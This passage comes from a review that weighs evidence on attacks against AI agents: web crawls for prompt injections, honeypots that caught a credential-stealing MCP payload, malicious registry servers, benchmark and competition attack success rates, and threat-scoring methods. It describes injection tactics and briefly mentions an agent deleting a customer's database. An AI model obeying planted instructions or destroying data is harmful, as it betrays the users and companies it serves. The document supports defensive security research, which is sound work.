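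Those 170 injections were on at most 151 pages. Even if all of these pages were in the Common Crawl sample, harmful injections would appear on about one page in eight million. The earlier example of an imaginary company assumed that its agents read a million pages a year and meet one injection in every 10,000 pages, and that the company loses $10,000 a year as a result. At one in eight million, with the same success rate and loss per success, its expected loss would be about $13 a year.

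Agents don't read pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular sites than on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Injections were more common on job-listing and shopping sites, even among some popular sites. An agent that compares job offers may therefore meet more injections than one that reads major news sites. An attacker targeting a particular company can also plant instructions where that company's agent is likely to look.

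Here too, the ranking depends on whether one counts injections or hosts. The wording with the most injections asks for random numbers and accounts for 3,504 injections on 373 hosts. Another, which tells the AI to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appears on the most hosts, with 1,023 injections across 1,018 of them.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each with two to three billion web pages. Software looked for common injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the text by purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to keep AI agents away, or search-engine manipulation meant to make AI systems recommend a business. Google found few injections that it considered malicious, meaning attempts to steal data or destroy files, and these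 mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Google reports that malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no counts. If the counts were small, such as a rise from 25 to 33, the increase could easily be chance. Repeated scans also find many of the same pages again. When Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of their pages, 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. Monthly scans therefore measure how many injections are in place, not how many are new that month.

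### Reports from security companies

Security companies tend to emphasise more serious cases. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes 13 cases found in data that its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, collects from real web traffic. One was a scam page for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Other pages contained instructions for agents to delete a database or sign up for a paid plan. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled a working ad-checking agent.

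Unit 42 reports that 28.6% of the attempts in its data aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. Harmful commands of all kinds made up only about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from repetition, since one site with hundreds of identical pages can dominate a count of injections. Unit 42's percentages may also be based on few cases, since they almost exactly match 6, 3 and 2 out of 21, although larger totals would also fit.

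The two companies also judge similar text differently. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wants rather than the damage done, so it counts a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database as critical whether or not any agent would obey it. Google considers a similar instruction to delete a user's files potentially devastating but unlikely to work.

Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the threat, and Unit 42 recommends four of the company's products as protection. Unit 42 does list the websites, so others can check its cases. But it doesn't say how many pages it examined, so readers can't tell whether such cases are common or rare.

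Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, found ten injections on live websites in April 2026, including attempts to delete files, send $5,000 through PayPal and obtain a secret key. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* presents the Forcepoint and Google results together as evidence that injections are increasingly common on the web. The ten examples show that people do plant harmful instructions, but they can't show that the practice is widespread, because the number of pages searched is unknown.

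### What web searches miss

Public crawls don't include private email, company documents or most social media. An attack using EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described earlier, could not have appeared in one because the instructions would have arrived by email. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and send harmless text to other visitors, including Common Crawl.

Searching for known phrases misses attempts in other languages or unusual wording. The scam page in Unit 42's report used several languages, look-alike letters, encoded text and a script that assembled instructions after the page had loaded. An attacker who wants to steal money has more reason to hide an attempt than a site owner playing a prank does. The harmful share is therefore probably higher than these searches suggest, but estimating how much higher would require a search that finds hidden attempts as reliably as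 obvious ones.

A crawl also can't show whether an attempt succeeded, because it records what is on a page, not what happened to the agents that read it. The injections differ in how likely they are to reach an agent. About half of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were in headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page, so an agent that receives only the page's text never sees them.

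### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any visit to it is suspicious. Several research groups and companies have built honeypots that imitate Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers, which doesn't ask for a password by default. GreyNoise, a company that sells information about internet threats, ran Ollama honeypots and later described two campaigns against them. It also ran honeypots that imitated servers for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports on four Ollama decoys run on a university network and a commercial cloud service, and also gives figures for an earlier system called HIVE-AI. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a single server that imitated 14 kinds of AI service.

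| Decoys | Period | Activity recorded | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise, Ollama | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Two campaigns |
| GreyNoise, MCP | Reported November 2025 | Not given as a count | No attacks specific to MCP |
| HIVE-AI, five services | 20 days | 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses | All described as attack requests |
| Elzer and colleagues, Ollama | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses | 79% asked for information about models or software |
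| Hammouchi and Lenzini, 14 services | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses | 601 requests carried a program for stealing credentials |

These totals are poor measures of how many people are attacking AI systems. SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign* reports that 80,469 of GreyNoise's sessions occurred in 12 days around the new year. Without that surge, the total would have been 10,934. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, 22% of all requests.

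A comparison of decoy designs can change depending on whether requests or addresses are counted. Elzer and colleagues ran two decoys that gave fixed answers and two that adapted their answers to earlier requests. The fixed decoys received more requests (203,303 to 87,584), but slightly more addresses contacted the adaptive ones (1,859 to 1,799). Request counts alone would therefore suggest that fixed decoys attract more attackers, even though address counts show little difference.

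Most visitors seem to have been looking for available models. Over half of the prompts sent to Elzer and colleagues' decoys were simple arithmetic, such as seven times eight, which can confirm that a model works. Research companies also routinely scan the whole internet, so a request for a list of models may not come from an attacker. Hammouchi and Lenzini found that 71% of addresses sent only one request.

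Clear attempts at exploitation were much rarer. Elzer and colleagues recorded at least 96 requests, about three in every 10,000, that put a file path or web address where a model's name belonged. Some tried to read password files or cloud credentials. Others pointed to addresses that record whether a server has connected to them. Security testers use this technique to check for server-side request forgery, and attackers use it to find targets, so people who run decoys often can't tell a test from an attack. The first campaign GreyNoise observed also used the technique, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*.

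Elzer and colleagues describe a visitor who tried several attacks in succession and also tried to create a model with a built-in instruction to send users' data to an address under example.com. That domain is reserved for documentation, so the instruction could not have delivered data to anyone. An automatic count would still include it as an attempt to steal data.

### The credential thief in the decoys

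The best evidence of a harmful attempt comes from Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot. One of their decoys imitated LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many language models. LiteLLM can test the connection to an MCP tool, and the test request can name a program for the server to start. Requests from three addresses used this function to submit a hidden program that would have searched the server for passwords and for keys to services such as OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and Stripe.

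The program would have returned the stolen keys inside the description of an invented tool. A company watching for suspicious outgoing connections might not notice, since the keys would leave in what looked like an ordinary reply. The attempt failed because the decoy ran nothing and contained no real keys. Three days after the first version, a second arrived that could search more kinds of cloud systems, which suggests someone was still developing the program.

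This attack consisted of 601 requests from three addresses, carrying two versions of what was probably one program. It accounts for 2.5% of the requests that the honeypot received but only 0.13% of the addresses. Three addresses are too few to estimate how common such attacks are elsewhere. Hammouchi and Lenzini treat their study as a check that the honeypot works and make no claims about the wider internet.

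The attack abused ordinary server software that happened to be part of an AI system and didn't need to fool a language model, so under OWASP's Agentic list it fits unexpected code execution better than goal hijack. It is consistent with the preference for familiar methods that Pustozerova and colleagues describe, because it used a new method of entry to steal credentials, which is a long-established crime.

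GreyNoise ran three MCP decoys in 2025: one open to anyone, one that required a key, and one that imitated a developer's server with an exposed key. *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (mbgsec, 2025) reports that none of them attracted an attack specific to MCP. This result is somewhat more credible because GreyNoise sells threat information and gains little from finding no threat. But the result and the 2026 attack don't together show a trend, because that attack targeted a LiteLLM function that the decoys may not have imitated.

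Honeypots of this kind record only attacks that come to them, while an agent goes out and reads mail, web pages and files. They can measure attacks on the servers around a model but detect almost no indirect prompt injection. They also attract people who scan every address on the internet, so they provide little evidence about attackers who choose a particular company. Traffic to one decoy is also a poor guide to traffic to another. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, 65% of source addresses contacted only one of the four decoys.

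### Malicious components in registries

Chu cites a study that found 47 malicious MCP servers on public registries, the catalogues from which developers install software. The servers stole credentials, ran an attacker's code or secretly changed the results that tools returned to agents. The attackers had built and published working components, which takes more effort than typing a line on a web page.

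Calculating a rate requires the number of components the researchers examined. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites registries' reports of more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP servers and a separate analysis of 67,057 registry entries. Dividing 47 by these totals gives about one in 450 or one in 1,400, but neither is a real rate because the numbers come from different studies and may cover different registries and dates.

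Both figures are close to the one in 1,000 that put supply-chain compromise first for the imaginary company, and well above the one in 10,000 that put it last. But the company's risk depends on the components it installs. If its developers choose only well-known ones, the malicious share of their installations may be far lower than the registry's.

A count of entries is also a poor measure of how many people are harmed. If 46 of the 47 servers had ten users each and the last had 50,000, removing the 46 would protect only 460 users. An attacker can also easily upload many copies of one component, which raises the count without necessarily harming more people. A scan misses anything the registry removed before the researchers looked. The same limits apply to scans of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent.

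### Exploited flaws, bug bounties and developers' logs

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. An entry for an agent framework is stronger evidence than a visit to a decoy, because someone has used the flaw against a real system. But each flaw gets one entry, whether attackers exploited it once or in a large campaign. Hammouchi and Lenzini mention one such campaign, ShadowRay, which targeted Ray, software for spreading AI work across many computers. Like other vulnerability registers, the catalogue also usually leaves out cases in which an agent obeys a hostile web page.

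Bug bounties, such as the one Google runs for its AI products, pay outside researchers to report flaws. If a company doubles its rewards, it will probably receive more reports even if its products are no weaker and no more people are attacking them. Bounty reports are therefore closer to test results than to attempts by adversaries. They show which attacks are possible and where researchers are looking.

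Companies that run AI models are in a much better position to measure attempts. A developer whose agent reads millions of pages and emails could calculate the share that contain injections. This would give a rate for what agents actually read, which no crawl can provide. Google runs such a model, but it used Common Crawl for its published search because the archive is easy to access and others can repeat the work. A threat report that describes only selected cases of misuse, without total traffic, doesn't give such a rate.

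### How well the attempts fit the defence effect

If the defence effect explains the low count of prompt injection incidents, there should be many serious attempts. But on public web pages, attempts to steal or destroy something are rare and mostly crude. This better supports the simpler explanation that few attackers are trying, at least by this route. The total number of encounters with harmful instructions could still be large. If agents worldwide read 100 billion pages a year at random, a rate of one in eight million would mean 12,500 encounters.

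The defence effect also requires that attempts fail because of defences. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections the team had found, in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and commercial models in 0.6%.

These models had none of the filters or permission limits that a company might add, so most of the injections would fail even without such defences, and their failure is weak evidence that the defences work. The models' own training may have helped them resist, since commercial models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs and small models in only 5%. But about 13% of runs ended in errors, mainly because the page was too long for the model, which has nothing to do with security.

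The honeypots received hundreds of thousands of requests and recorded no successful attacks, but they were designed so that no attack could succeed. Their results therefore can't test the defence effect. That would require knowing what happened when the same requests reached real servers.

OWASP's explanation could still hold for email. Attackers can send a message directly to a chosen company, and many companies already filter their mail. If those filters block thousands of injections for each one that gets through, the defence effect could be strong in email even though it is weak on the web. This would be visible in companies' mail logs but not in a public crawl.

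### Attack classes without counts of attempts

The table compares the entries on OWASP's Agentic list with the evidence from these crawls, decoys and registry counts.

| Entry | Attempts observed |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Thousands of injections on web pages, few of them clearly harmful |
| Tool misuse | Indirect evidence from injections that order an agent to run commands |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Attempts to steal credentials from decoy servers |
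| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | 47 malicious MCP servers |
| Unexpected code execution | 601 requests to one decoy, from three addresses |
| Memory and context poisoning | No count |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | No count |
| Cascading failures | No count |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | No count |
| Rogue agents | No count, and often no outside attacker to observe |

The five entries without a count aren't necessarily rare, because these methods could hardly have detected them. A crawler records a page but not what an agent later stores in its memory, and a decoy that imitates a model server isn't connected to other agents that could send it forged messages. Hammouchi and Lenzini included a decoy vector database, of the kind agents use to store and retrieve documents. It can record outsiders' attempts to write to it directly, but it can't detect an attacker who gets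 an agent to store false information. To detect that, researchers would need a decoy agent with its own inbox and memory, and a record of where each stored note came from.

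## What security tests and research papers show about attack success

Crawls and decoys give some idea of how often people attack AI agents, but they rarely show how often those attacks succeed. Security tests estimate this success rate, which is P(success given attempt) in the expected-loss equation, for an attacker, a task and a defence chosen by the testers. They can't show how often attacks happen, since running a test twice doubles the number of attacks without increasing the threat.

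### Benchmarks for agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers can run on any model. InjecAgent is a benchmark for indirect prompt injection that places an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. Kumar and colleagues explain that it pairs each of 17 tools with each of 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 cases. Each attack appears in 17 cases, so an agent that falls for one attack with every tool fails 17 times.

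AgentDojo also tests indirect injection, in simulated email, banking, travel and office environments. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. It checks the final state of the environment, such as whether a payment went through, and not just the model's text. It also measures whether the agent completes its ordinary tasks, since an agent that refused every request would be secure but do no useful work.

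Agent Security Bench covers more kinds of attack. According to Baek and colleagues, it includes poisoned memories and backdoors as well as injections, and has 400 attack tasks in 10 scenarios, with more than 400 tools. It compares 27 methods of attack and defence.

Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. Baek and colleagues distinguish attacks that change a model's response, attacks that change an agent's plan or chosen action, and attacks that cause a verifiable change in an outside system. Suppose 100 injections tell a banking agent to send money. In 60 cases the model writes that it will obey, in 40 it calls the payment tool, and in 10 the transfer goes through. A tester could report a success rate of 60%, 40% or 10%. If "loss per success" means the stolen money, the expected-loss equation should use the 10% rate.

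### Two public competitions

A fixed benchmark soon goes out of date because attackers invent new methods and developers train models against old ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past systems with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Competitions keep tests current by paying people to find new attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran two large ones with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the second.

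| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Usual test of success | The agent broke a stated policy | The agent did something harmful and hid it from the user |

The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average of 12.7%, much higher than 3.4%, because it divides successes by user sessions, which apparently could contain several attempts. In the later competition, participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. The success rate in either competition could therefore be reported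 as about 3% or about 13%.

The similar rates don't show that models failed to improve between the competitions, since the models, scenarios and tests of success all changed. The later test was stricter in one way, because an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer met other criteria, such as hiding the attack. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 8.5%. The model carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer met the other criteria in only about 53% of those cases. For estimating losses, 8.5% is the relevant figure if the attacker needs the theft to stay secret, while 16% is closer if the harm is an irreversible payment.

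In the 2025 competition, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while direct injections, which the attacker typed into the chat, succeeded in 5.7%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct ones. Differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap, but it is still a good reason to report the two kinds separately, even though the OWASP LLM list combines them in one entry.

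Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Their participants could read the conversation before writing an injection and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would often have to guess both. The bound doesn't cover attacks that develop over several exchanges, because participants couldn't respond to what the agent did.

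### One model with several success rates

Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the choice of attacks matters. It was the most resistant model in the later competition. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from it and ran them against every model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the model faced "very strong" attacks in a separate Gray Swan benchmark.

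| Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition, including those by less experienced participants | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 4.7% |

The highest rate is about nine times the lowest for the same model. Some of the difference may come from the tasks and how success was defined. Which figure a company should use depends partly on who is likely to attack it. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages worked on commercial models in only 0.6% of runs, but a skilled attacker targeting one company would probably succeed more often.

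The choice of attacks can also change how models rank. Attacks in the competition succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, by a wide margin. But when Dziemian and colleagues used the selected attacks, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% against Nova 1 Premier and 45% against Gemini. OpenAI's o3 was added late to the 2025 competition, when participants had already found effective attacks, and this may have made it look more vulnerable than it was.

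### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails can often try again. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others. The chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%. The general formula is

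P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success per attempt and n is the number of attempts. With p at 1%, ten attempts give 9.6%, and an attacker needs 69 for an even chance. Halving p to 0.5% reduces the figure for 100 attempts only to 39%.

Some developers now publish attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts in system cards, the documents that accompany new models and describe their capabilities and safety tests. VentureBeat gives results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, gives results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The table compares these results, and The Decoder's figures for Opus 4.5, with the formula's predictions.

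| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

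Every measured figure is below the prediction, probably because some targets are harder than others. If half of all tasks have a 2% success rate per attempt and the other half can't be attacked successfully, the average is still 1%. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once.

The later competition shows the same unevenness. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. The estimate is rough because participants didn't divide their attempts evenly, but the gap is large.

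Attempts can also affect each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from the agent's responses might have a 1% chance of success on each of the first 50 attempts and a 2% chance on each of the next 50. The chance of at least one success would then be 78%, compared with 63% if the chance stayed at 1% for all 100 attempts. An attack that has worked once is also much more likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded against the same model.

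People also share and reuse successful attacks. One template in the later competition told the agent that it was in a simulation. With only small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant submitted all 63 successful versions. Counting these as 63 separate discoveries would exaggerate how many people could find such an attack.

Shared weaknesses matter most when many companies use the same model. Suppose an attacker sends one injection to 100 companies, and each has a 1% chance of falling for it. If the results are independent, the attacker can expect one victim. If the injection works either everywhere or nowhere, the attacker has a 1% chance of 100 victims and a 99% chance of none. The expected number of victims and the expected loss are the same in both cases, but losses at many companies at once are far more likely in the second.

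A company can also misuse the success rate for many attempts in the expected-loss equation. If each of 100 attempts has a 1% chance of success, the company should expect one successful attack. The chance of at least one success is 63%, and multiplying that by the 100 attempts would wrongly predict 63 successful attacks. The 63% figure is suitable only if the company counts the whole campaign of 100 attempts as one, or if only the first success matters, for example because the attacker wants a secret that only needs to be stolen once.

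### What system cards add

Success rates vary with the kind of work an agent does. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, while a single attack through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. In the later competition, attacks succeeded more often on average against agents that called tools (4.8%) than against those that operated a computer through screenshots (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). Opus 4.5, however, was most vulnerable when operating a computer. A company therefore needs results for the model it uses and the kind of work it assigns.

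Attack success rates for one model also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reported the best result up to then on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Opus 5, from July 2026, then did better. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% against Mythos 5. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the best result at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%. These comparisons come from Anthropic, which benefits from them, although an outside company made the benchmark.

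According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, up to about 2.3% of such tasks could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. The scenarios are not a random sample, and a future attacker may use methods that the testers didn't think of.

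Anthropic says on its page about prompt-injection defences that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems. A low attack success rate in automated tests may therefore underestimate what a skilled person could achieve.

System cards offer some evidence on OWASP's claim that strong defences keep the number of recorded prompt injections low. VentureBeat reports that in coding tests of Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, they reduced the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Blocking about 70% of the coding attacks that would otherwise succeed would cut incidents to about a third, which seems too small a reduction to push the most important threat out of the top ten on its own.

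Defences inside the model may have a larger effect. Success rates in the later competition ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, a factor of 17, and Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training explain more of this variation than its general ability does. Companies can also limit an agent's permissions, but these comparisons don't measure the effect of doing so. Defences could therefore have a large combined effect in a well-designed product, even if added safeguards account for only part of it.

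Published research gives less reason for confidence in defences. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Only 278 of these included a test of the safeguard against that attack. They judged the protection strong in 32 of the tested cases, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Companies' unpublished defences may be better. Companies can also combine several partial defences, but this adds little protection if the defences miss the same attacks.

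### What the tests leave out

A success rate measures only the attacks that researchers tested. Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent with their registry of agent incidents, which divides agents and their components into 12 surfaces where something can go wrong. InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of them: 434 to workplace assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. The other nine surfaces, which include memory stores, MCP servers and groups of agents, have no cases.

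Every InjecAgent case also has an attacker, unlike the registry's 92 safety failures. An agent could pass all 1,054 cases and still delete a customer's database by mistake, as happened at Replit. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for such failures by varying an agent's workload, permissions, stored state and ability to recover from problems, without adding hostile content. They caution against using the number of incidents on each surface to decide which tests to build first.

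In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps across several benchmarks. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 types. They then made a grid of four attacker goals by six kinds of technique, and marked the cells covered by InjecAgent, AgentDojo and HarmBench, which tests whether attackers can make models produce harmful content. The three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%.

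The three benchmarks don't test service disruption, which includes attacks that make a model run slowly or use far more computing power than it needs. Three more benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues checked don't test it either. Success rates from these six benchmarks therefore can't support or contradict the rise of unbounded consumption, the closest entry to service disruption, on OWASP's 2026 LLM list. However, published attacks have multiplied the amount of text a model generates by 46 and its response time by 100.

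The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight. Iyer and colleagues calculate that about 80% of the attack types fall in cells that the benchmarks cover, because researchers have concentrated on the same few areas. Neither percentage reflects how much damage the missing attacks could do.

Oddly, Iyer and colleagues placed none of their 507 attack types in the grid's cell for stealing information through indirect injection, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover it. Their audit leaves out Agent Security Bench and the newer benchmarks for MCP, so some public test may still cover service disruption. Even so, six well-known benchmarks all omit that category, which is a serious gap.

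Of the 22 studies of working agents that Baek and colleagues examined closely, only seven tested a defence. Few followed an attack from one session to another, even though an attack that succeeds immediately may not persist. A test of memory poisoning has to cover both the planting of a false memory and the agent's use of it in a later task. AgentLAB, one of the newer benchmarks, separates these two stages.

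### Why the number of papers doesn't measure danger

The amount researchers have written about a threat is an unreliable basis for ranking it, as the data behind *Agents of Chaos* show. For this review, which sorts attacks by decisive mechanism, Truong-Le and colleagues counted both the distinct attacks in each class and the papers that describe them.

| Class | Distinct attacks | Papers |
|---|---|---|
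| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Skills and supply-chain attacks | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors | 19 | 14 |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 12 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | 4 |

Tool attacks rank first by number of attacks, while prompt injection ranks first by number of papers. Counting papers also moves memory poisoning up from fourth to joint second, and attacks on computer-use and coding agents down from fifth to seventh. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that these numbers measure what the literature contains, not how common or severe the attacks are, and that attacks from the same source aren't independent observations.

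A class can have many distinct attacks because its tools have many parts to manipulate, such as names, descriptions and settings. Ten variations tested in one paper may add several attacks to the total, even if no criminal has used any of them. But thousands of thefts by one familiar method would count as a single attack, because the review merges cases that differ only in wording or victim.

Researchers tend to study what interests them and what they have the resources to test. A team can test a prompt injection with a few lines of text and access to a model, while a realistic study of a compromised supplier needs much more preparation. Journals and conferences also prefer new results, so researchers have little reason to keep publishing about a method that everyone already understands, even if criminals rely on it.

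The choice of search terms affects the count. Truong-Le and colleagues used seven groups of search terms, including one specifically for agent skills and supply chains. That group produced 50 of the 186 candidate sources and 19 of the 98 they kept. A reviewer who searched less for that topic would probably have found fewer supply-chain attacks.

Counting attacks by name can also inflate the total, because one method may have many names. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for one automated method of getting past a model's safety training, spread over 376 papers. They reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct groups, but had to judge which variations were the same. Their collection contains three papers from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026, but this hundredfold increase in papers doesn't mean that attacks became a hundred times as dangerous.

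Iyer and colleagues, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argue that the field neglects service disruption, which appears in only 49 papers, compared with 712 for jailbreaking. They may be right, since a successful attack could run up a very large computing bill. But the small number of papers doesn't show whether the danger is high or low. Judging whether the topic deserves more attention would require figures for how often such attacks occur and how much they cost.

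## Methods for scoring and ordering threats

Counts of attempts, success rates and estimates of damage must be combined to produce a ranking. The methods for combining them differ most in what they score. Some score a single flaw in a product, some score a whole class of flaws or attacks, and others score one organisation's deployed system, with its own tools, data and defences.

| Method | What it scores | Main inputs | Output |
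|---|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | One flaw | How an attack works and what it can damage | 0 to 10 |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | One published flaw | Facts about the flaw and records of past exploitation | Probability of exploitation within 30 days |
| CWE Top 25 | A class of software weakness | Number of recorded flaws and their average CVSS score | 0 to 100, then an order |
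| MITRE's top ATT&CK techniques | A method attackers use | Reported use, links to other methods, available defences | An order |
| OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) | A flaw in a particular agent | CVSS score, ten features of the agent, known exploits, defences | 0 to 10 |
| Multi-criteria weighting | Whatever the analyst chooses | Scores on several criteria, and a weight for each | A weighted total |
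| Attack trees and graphs | Routes through a particular system | The steps of an attack and what each requires | Routes, sometimes with a score |
| Open FAIR | A loss to a particular organisation | Frequency and size of losses | Money |

### Scores for single flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident teams, maintains it. For the Base metrics, an assessor records how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. The assessor also rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in systems connected to it. Two further groups of metrics describe whether attackers are exploiting the flaw (Threat) and how the affected organisation uses the product (Environmental). FIRST's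 *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that in version 4.0 both groups have worst-case values until someone supplies more accurate ones.

Only the organisation that runs the product can supply the Environmental values, so a published score usually omits them. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, notes that a Base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) offers a calculator for adding the missing values.

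Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that version 3.1 gives each answer a number and uses these numbers to calculate an impact score and an exploitability score. The second formula is

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

An easy attack over the internet that needs no privileges and no help from a user gets a score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.9. If a user has to do something, such as open a file, the last multiplier falls to 0.62 and the score falls by 27%, to 2.8. The multipliers are a convention that makes assessors' scores comparable, and nobody observed that needing a user's help prevents 27% of attacks. CVSS version 4.0 replaced this formula with a table of scores based on experts' comparisons.

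EPSS, which FIRST also runs, uses evidence of actual attacks. Its statistical model compares flaws that attackers have exploited with flaws they have not, using information such as a flaw's age and whether working exploit code is public. It estimates the probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, not the probability that a particular company will be attacked. Spektion, a security vendor, contrasts EPSS, which gives every organisation the same priorities, with AIVSS, which each organisation calculates for itself.

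EPSS covers only flaws with a CVE number, so it usually can't score cases in which an agent obeys a hostile web page.

### Scores for classes

MITRE's yearly CWE Top 25 turns scores for single flaws into a ranking of classes of software weakness. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* describes a calculation based on 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025:

danger score = frequency × severity × 100

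Frequency is the number of records in the class, and severity is their average CVSS score. MITRE rescales both to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest value found in any class and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest.

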